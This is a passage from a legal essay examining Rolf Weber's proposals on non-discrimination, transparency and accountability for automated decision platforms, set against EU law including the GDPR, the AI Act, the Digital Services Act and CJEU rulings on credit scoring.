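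A lot therefore depends on who decides what "suitable" means. If the platform learned this definition from the ratings of past managers who disliked career gaps, the first row of the table may just record their prejudice. A court could examine this when it asks whether the criterion is necessary, but neither the statutes nor Weber prescribes a statistical measure. Weber's broad concept of discrimination makes it harder to choose one, because each of these measures is a plausible reading of fairness.

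### Better information rather than more

Applicants could do more with their rights if they knew how the platform worked. Weber's second value is transparency, by which he means information good enough for the people affected to understand a process. He stresses that this requires better information, not more of it. In 2020 he named three elements of transparency. The information must be publicly available and reliable, with a legal framework to support its quality. The recipient must be a holder of rights. There must also be procedures for disclosing the information in time and keeping it visible.

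The recipient's rights matter most here because they distinguish transparency from merely publishing information. A platform can publish a long description of its algorithm without being obliged to answer anyone's questions about it.

Weber is less consistent about what platforms should disclose. In 2020 and 2021 he called for a culture of transparency that includes access to the structure of algorithms and to the datasets. But he also wrote in 2020 that it may be better to disclose an algorithm's logic, meaning the type of input data, the expected output, and the variables and their weight. His 2022 article is clearer. Citing his earlier work with Simon Henseler, he reports the prevailing view that companies must disclose the basic assumptions of an algorithm but not the algorithm itself.

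How much to explain depends on the recipient and on how important the decision is. In a medical example from Braun Binder and colleagues, a doctor who uses AI to interpret an X-ray has to be able to judge how reliable the AI is, while the patient usually only needs to know that AI contributed to the diagnosis. Weber also considers labels for algorithmic systems and a public register of those the administration uses. People often don't know an algorithm is involved, and a register would help with that, but the one he describes wouldn't list private hiring platforms.

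Weber distinguishes local interpretability, which concerns a single decision, from global interpretability, which concerns the general rules of the model. On the hiring platform, a local explanation might be that an applicant was rejected because of a two-year gap in her résumé. A global explanation would be that the model deducts points from anyone with a gap. Only the global explanation would lead someone to ask who tends to have gaps. Weber accordingly connects global interpretability with non-discrimination.

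### A model from platform law

Weber's main example of binding transparency is Article 5 of EU Regulation 2019/1150, which protects businesses that reach consumers through online platforms and search engines. Platforms have to state the main parameters that determine rankings and the reasons for their relative importance. They must also say whether businesses can pay to influence their position, but they don't have to disclose their algorithms.

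A hotel on a booking site can thus learn that customer reviews count for more than photographs, which is useful and about as much detail as most hotel owners would want. Associations can also sue on behalf of businesses, so enforcement doesn't depend on a single hotel taking a platform to court. But a hotel that suspects the description is false has few ways to check it. The regulation also protects only businesses that offer goods or services to consumers, so it doesn't cover job applicants.

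EU legislators have since extended the approach Weber praised. The Digital Services Act of 2022 requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems to all users. In November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing Regulation 2019/1150, which Weber had used as his example, largely because newer laws cover the same matters.

### Doubts about disclosure

Weber recognizes that transparency often falls short because people don't read notices, don't understand them, or are confused by too much information. He expects this to get worse with machine learning because its systems are so complex, and he wants soft law to concentrate on making information easier to understand. He would weigh transparency against companies' legitimate interest in their trade secrets case by case. He accepts less disclosure for some police uses, since forecasts of where crime is likely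 lose their value if the police must announce them early.

In 2020 Weber cited Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's *Seeing without knowing*, but only to support the point that a general notice about the use of AI doesn't let people assess the risks. Ananny and Crawford go much further, arguing that looking inside a system is not the same as understanding it, and that disclosure achieves little if its recipients have no power to change anything. They add that disclosure can bury important facts under unimportant ones and that it goes out of date when the system changes. They also deny that transparency necessarily creates trust, which is a problem for Weber, who expects it to.

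Weber's three elements answer some of this. A recipient with enforceable rights has some power, and continuous disclosure is less likely to go out of date. The point about trust is harder to answer. An honest explanation may show people that a platform treats them badly, which would be a good reason to trust it less. Transparency is still valuable in that case as a means of challenging the platform.

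### The ruling on credit scores

The CJEU took this view of transparency in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her credit standing as insufficient. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025). The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided it.

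According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision. The company has to describe the procedure and principles so that she can tell which of her personal data it used and how. Giving her a complex formula isn't enough, because she couldn't understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result.

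This is very close to what Weber had recommended, since the court also prefers an understandable explanation of the logic to the code itself. A company that wants to keep something secret must give the information to an authority or court, which then weighs trade secrets against the customer's interest, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). Weber had asked for these interests to be balanced but had not said who should do it, which left open the possibility that companies would do it themselves and rarely decide against their own interests.

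The ruling helps less with discrimination. If the hiring platform's decision falls under the same GDPR rules, a rejected applicant could learn that she would have been shortlisted without the gap in her career, but not that the platform shortlists twice as many men. According to a paper on transparent algorithms published by the Austrian Parliament, the GDPR serves individual rights and is poorly suited to analysing systematic discrimination against groups.

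### From the guidelines to the AI Act

The AI Act deals with systems as a whole. The 2019 guidelines influenced it most clearly in two articles of the Commission's draft. The article on data addressed the guidelines' concern with bias, and the article on transparency addressed their demand for explanations. The risk-based approach came from the Commission's White Paper of February 2020. Neither that approach nor the duty to run a risk management system had much basis in the earlier ethics documents.

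The values changed when they were turned into legal rules. Under the guidelines, operators should explain decisions to the people affected, but Article 13 of the draft required providers to inform the organisations that use a system. Fairness mostly became rules about data and procedure.

Weber was surprised that the draft contained no express principle of non-discrimination. According to a paragraph by Braun Binder and colleagues that he cites on this point, the draft relied mainly on its transparency requirements, and the Commission could leave the principle out because the EU already had more developed discrimination law than Switzerland. That is a fair reason not to repeat the ban, but it doesn't apply where existing discrimination law has gaps.

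The final Act of 2024 still has no general ban on discrimination by AI, though it leaves existing discrimination law in force. Article 10 is more explicit than the draft was. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. Training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. If there is no other effective way to find and correct bias, providers may process sensitive data such as ethnic origin under strict conditions. This matters because providers cannot compare outcomes between groups without knowing who belongs to them.

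Article 10 comes close to the duty that Weber proposed in 2021, at least for the data. Systems that filter job applications count as high-risk, so Article 10 would apply to the invented platform if its software meets the Act's definition of AI. Even error-free data could produce the 60-to-30 result, because the women do have more career gaps. The provider would have to examine this bias, but the Act doesn't say which measure of fairness to use or when the remaining difference is acceptable. A provider that neglects the duty risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company, and none of the money goes to the applicants.

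Article 13 of the final Act requires the provider's instructions to let the employer interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. Where appropriate, the instructions must also state how well the system performs for specific groups of people. The employer may therefore learn that the system performs differently for men and women, but the article does not give applicants a right to the same information.

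Other provisions partly make up for this. Employers must tell applicants that they use such a system, and Article 86 gives anyone significantly affected by a decision the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation again concerns only one person. But Article 77 lets public authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, demand the documentation the Act requires if they need it for their work. An equality body could therefore obtain the platform's own bias analysis, the evidence a rejected applicant would otherwise lack.

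## Who must answer for an automated decision

Even after an equality body obtains a hiring platform's bias analysis, somebody must justify the results and bear the consequences. Weber calls this accountability, which he defines as one person's duty to explain and justify decisions to another against set criteria. *Socio-Ethical Values and Legal Rules on Automated Platforms* extends the duty to everyone involved in running an AI system, but when several companies are accountable, each can refer a complaint to the next.

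### The three elements

In 2021 Weber named three elements of accountability: timely information, standards that bind those in charge, and sanctions. In his 2010 conference paper *Accountability in the Internet of Things*, about the network of everyday objects that exchange data, he had argued that people need information to measure conduct against the standards and must then be able to penalize failure.

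Transparency covers only the first element. Responsibility means being in charge of something, and an engineer can be responsible for a model without having to answer to its users. Weber blurs the distinction between responsibility and accountability in 2020, when he also describes accountability as assuming responsibility for one's actions and decisions.

Liability, a legal duty to compensate for a loss, is one possible sanction. The 2010 paper distinguishes "explanatory" accountability, a duty to answer questions, from "amendatory" accountability, a duty to grant redress. Either duty can exist without the other. A regulator may fine a bank that cannot justify its scoring model, even if no customer has lost money. A manufacturer under strict liability must pay for a defect no matter how well it explains itself.

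In 2010, Weber also counted the market as a form of accountability, since a business that ignores its customers loses them. Market pressure doesn't help with many automated decisions. A hiring platform's customers, for example, are employers, who may be happy with a system that treats applicants badly.

### Ethics committees

Weber proposes a national ethics committee that would issue general guidelines on developing and using AI, so that companies know what to expect. He also proposes that companies have their own ethics committees to advise the people who run their systems. Members of a company's committee should be independent of the corporate bodies, and they could also consider fundamental rights and effects on society.

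A national committee can supply standards and a company committee can help apply them, but neither can impose sanctions itself. Weber doesn't ask companies to publish the advice they receive, so the people affected may never learn that a company ignored it.

Experience with company committees is mixed. Axon, the American maker of Tasers, followed its ethics board in 2019 when the board advised against face recognition on police body cameras. In 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against a trial of drones armed with Tasers. After a school shooting, Axon announced plans for such drones anyway. Nine members resigned publicly, the only sanction available to them, and the company paused the project.

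National committees can achieve more if legislators listen to them. Germany's Data Ethics Commission proposed five levels of risk for algorithmic systems in October 2019, and the European Commission cited the proposal in its White Paper on AI a few months later. But the sanctions in that case came from the legislation, not from the committee's proposal.

### Impact assessments

Weber's second proposal is a social or human rights impact assessment, modelled on the data protection impact assessment under Article 35 of the GDPR. Organisations must carry out the GDPR assessment before processing data in ways that are likely to put people's rights at high risk. They describe the processing, ask whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and plan safeguards. If a high risk remains, they must consult the data protection authority. Weber would widen the review to cover collective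 values, public participation and discrimination, and he wants academics, civil society groups and people who may be affected to take part.

An assessment produces information, although the GDPR doesn't require organisations to publish it. Standards are a harder problem, because a data protection assessment measures a project against the GDPR, but no comparable text exists for "collective values". A company could therefore choose criteria that its system already meets. Sanctions exist only if a statute makes the assessment compulsory and somebody can challenge a bad one.

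*Bridges*, a 2020 English Court of Appeal case, illustrates the value of such a challenge. South Wales Police had written a data protection impact assessment before scanning crowds with face recognition software, but it took a lawsuit to establish that the assessment was deficient. The court found it deficient because the assessment wrongly treated the scanning as compatible with the right to private life. The police had also not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

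Evidence from New York is less encouraging. Since July 2023 the city has enforced a law requiring employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. A missing audit isn't always a breach, because the law covers only tools that largely replace human discretion. But employers decide whether their own tools qualify, and outsiders can't easily check.

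### Records, supervisors and terms of service

Weber also wants datasets, processes and decisions to be traceable, as the OECD principles recommend. Without records, no expert could rerun a hiring platform's old applications to find out why it rejected so many women. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and organisations that use them must keep the logs for at least six months. Traceability provides evidence for someone with the power to demand it, but by itself it doesn't set a standard for the decision or penalise a bad one.

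"Algorithm vigilance" could meet all three elements. Weber takes the idea from a Council of Europe report and says only that supervisory authorities could watch algorithms as they watch other risky markets. Medicines are a natural comparison, because manufacturers must keep reporting side effects after a drug goes on sale. His 2010 paper adds some detail. It describes Swiss banks' independent auditors, who have an unlimited right to information, and suggests an oversight board that could examine confidential business matters. It also calls for a supervisory body that can intervene when companies fall below accepted standards.

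The AI Act similarly requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale and to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. These incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The comparison with medicines is limited because a patient usually notices a bad reaction, while a rejected applicant has no comparable sign of discrimination to report. A supervisor would have to look for discrimination in the statistics instead of waiting for complaints.

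Weber wants platforms to write terms of service that take account of everyone's interests instead of using contracts to impose private rules on weaker parties. If the terms promised human review of every exclusion, a user could sue a platform that broke that promise. But platforms write the terms themselves, and a dominant one faces little competitive pressure to make them generous. EU consumer law makes unfair standard terms unenforceable against consumers, but this doesn't oblige platforms to add better ones. And someone whom a platform never admitted may have no contract to rely on.

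### Article 22 of the GDPR

Binding law already restricted some automated decisions when Weber wrote. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

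Weber says little about Article 22 of the GDPR. In 2021 he called it a prohibition with exceptions and inferred that AI systems need a full assessment of their positive and negative effects. Article 22 contains no such duty. The closest duty is in Article 35, which expressly requires an impact assessment for extensive automated evaluation that leads to significant decisions.

Article 22 comes closer than anything else discussed so far to meeting Weber's three elements. People can demand meaningful information about the logic of the decision, the article sets a standard, and companies risk fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 82 of the GDPR also entitles people to compensation, including for non-material harm. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the CJEU held that claimants must prove actual damage, but that the damage need not be serious.

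The word "solely" is the rule's weak point, because a company might escape it by having an employee approve whatever the system recommends, or by buying the recommendation from somebody else.

### Who decided, the agency or the bank?

The CJEU considered the second possibility in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, the agency described its method in broad terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

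If that were right, SCHUFA would not owe her an explanation because it had made no decision, and the bank could not give her one because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates the score. The CJEU said this would create a gap in legal protection and a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22.

The CJEU therefore read "decision" broadly. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always reject a loan application when the score is too low. The CJEU held that where a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is itself an automated decision. It also confirmed Weber's reading of Article 22 as a prohibition, which applies even if the person affected doesn't invoke it.

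This result was not obvious. Verfassungsblog (2023) observes that nobody disputed that the scores were automatic or that refusing credit is significant, but that it was much less clear that a score is a decision. The reasoning also makes SCHUFA's duties depend on how banks behave, which SCHUFA doesn't control. If a bank began to weigh each application properly, the same score might stop being a decision.

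I still find the result convincing because it puts the duty to explain on the company that has the explanation. But it doesn't cover everything. Suppose a bank rejects everyone with a score below 90. SCHUFA can explain why a customer scored 87, but only the bank can justify the cut-off. Weber's principle that everyone involved should be accountable is useful here, provided each company answers for its own part.

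The ruling left open whether SCHUFA had broken the law. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the German court still had to determine whether the score was decisive in this case, whether an exception applied, and whether SCHUFA met the conditions for it. The court had already doubted that German law authorised the scoring, because the relevant provision regulates how companies use scores, not how agencies produce them.

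In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a wider package of changes to digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be structured as a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a first compromise draft among the member states dropped the change.

### The gap in liability law

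In his 2020 article, Weber says that product liability and tort rules do not fully cover the new risks, and he refers readers to his *Liability in the Internet of Things* (2017). He outlined the difficulties again at a Geneva conference. In *Liability for cybersecurity breaches and IoT* (2019), he points to the distinction between goods and services, which matters because product liability traditionally covered goods and lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software. General tort law requires a breach of a duty of care, and it is hard to establish who owed which duty when one company makes a device, another writes its software and a third runs the network.

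Weber lists options including a new definition of the duty of care, shared responsibility, certification, and voluntary or compulsory insurance, but does not choose among them. They solve different problems. Insurance ensures there is money to pay a claim. Shared responsibility helps an injured person mainly if she can recover the whole loss from one company and leave the companies to divide it among themselves.

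In 2021 Weber noted that the draft AI Act deliberately left liability out and that a separate proposal was due later that year. That proposal, the AI Liability Directive, came in September 2022. According to Ebert (2025), it aimed to offset the obstacles that people harmed by AI face in court. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

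The revised Product Liability Directive did pass. Latham & Watkins' *Neue EU Produkthaftungsrichtlinie tritt in Kraft* (2024) explains that it extends strict liability to software and AI systems, reduces the burden of proof, and applies from 9 December 2026. Courts can order disclosure, and where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they may presume a defect or its causal link to the damage. Kaufmann reports that a German bill to implement the directive was to apply from the same date.

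This resolves Weber's problem with goods and services for software, but it helps much less with automated decisions. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of private data. Its recitals say that pure economic loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability on their own. A manufacturer may therefore have to pay when its delivery robot breaks someone's leg, even if it was not at fault, but an applicant rejected by a hiring system has to rely on discrimination law or the GDPR.

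Online platforms can be liable too, but mainly for defective products that other traders sell through them, and only if the platform makes consumers think that it supplies the product itself. This product liability does not cover unfair rankings.

### New duties for users of AI and for large platforms

The AI Act turns Weber's human rights impact assessment into a legal duty for some organisations. Article 27 applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It does not cover an ordinary private employer. Before using a high-risk system, the organisations covered must identify who might be harmed and how, describe the human oversight, and plan what to do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. They must send the results to the supervisory authority. The Act's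 main list of maximum fines omits Article 27, so member states set the penalty.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 complements the SCHUFA ruling. It applies to the organisation that uses the system, so the bank must explain what part the score played. It also applies when an employee makes the final decision, which makes it harder to avoid than Article 22.

Both provisions depend on the Act's delayed rules for high-risk systems. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the two institutions agreed on a new timetable in May 2026, under which the rules for areas such as employment apply from December 2027. Parliament adopted its position in June, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

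The Digital Services Act (DSA) already applies. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess every year whether their services, including their algorithms, create systemic risks such as discrimination. They must reduce these risks, pay for an independent yearly audit and publish reports on the risks and the audit. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover, and users can seek compensation for losses caused by a breach of the DSA. These rules come much closer to full accountability than the voluntary committees and assessments Weber described.

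The quality of the assessments depends on whether the Commission reads them critically. In July 2025 it reached the preliminary view that the shopping platform Temu had relied on general information about the industry instead of examining its own marketplace for illegal products. The threat of a fine had not prevented this basic failing. The DSA also does not impose these duties on most hiring platforms. LinkedIn is large enough to qualify, but a specialist recruitment site with a few million users can rank applicants without a yearly audit.
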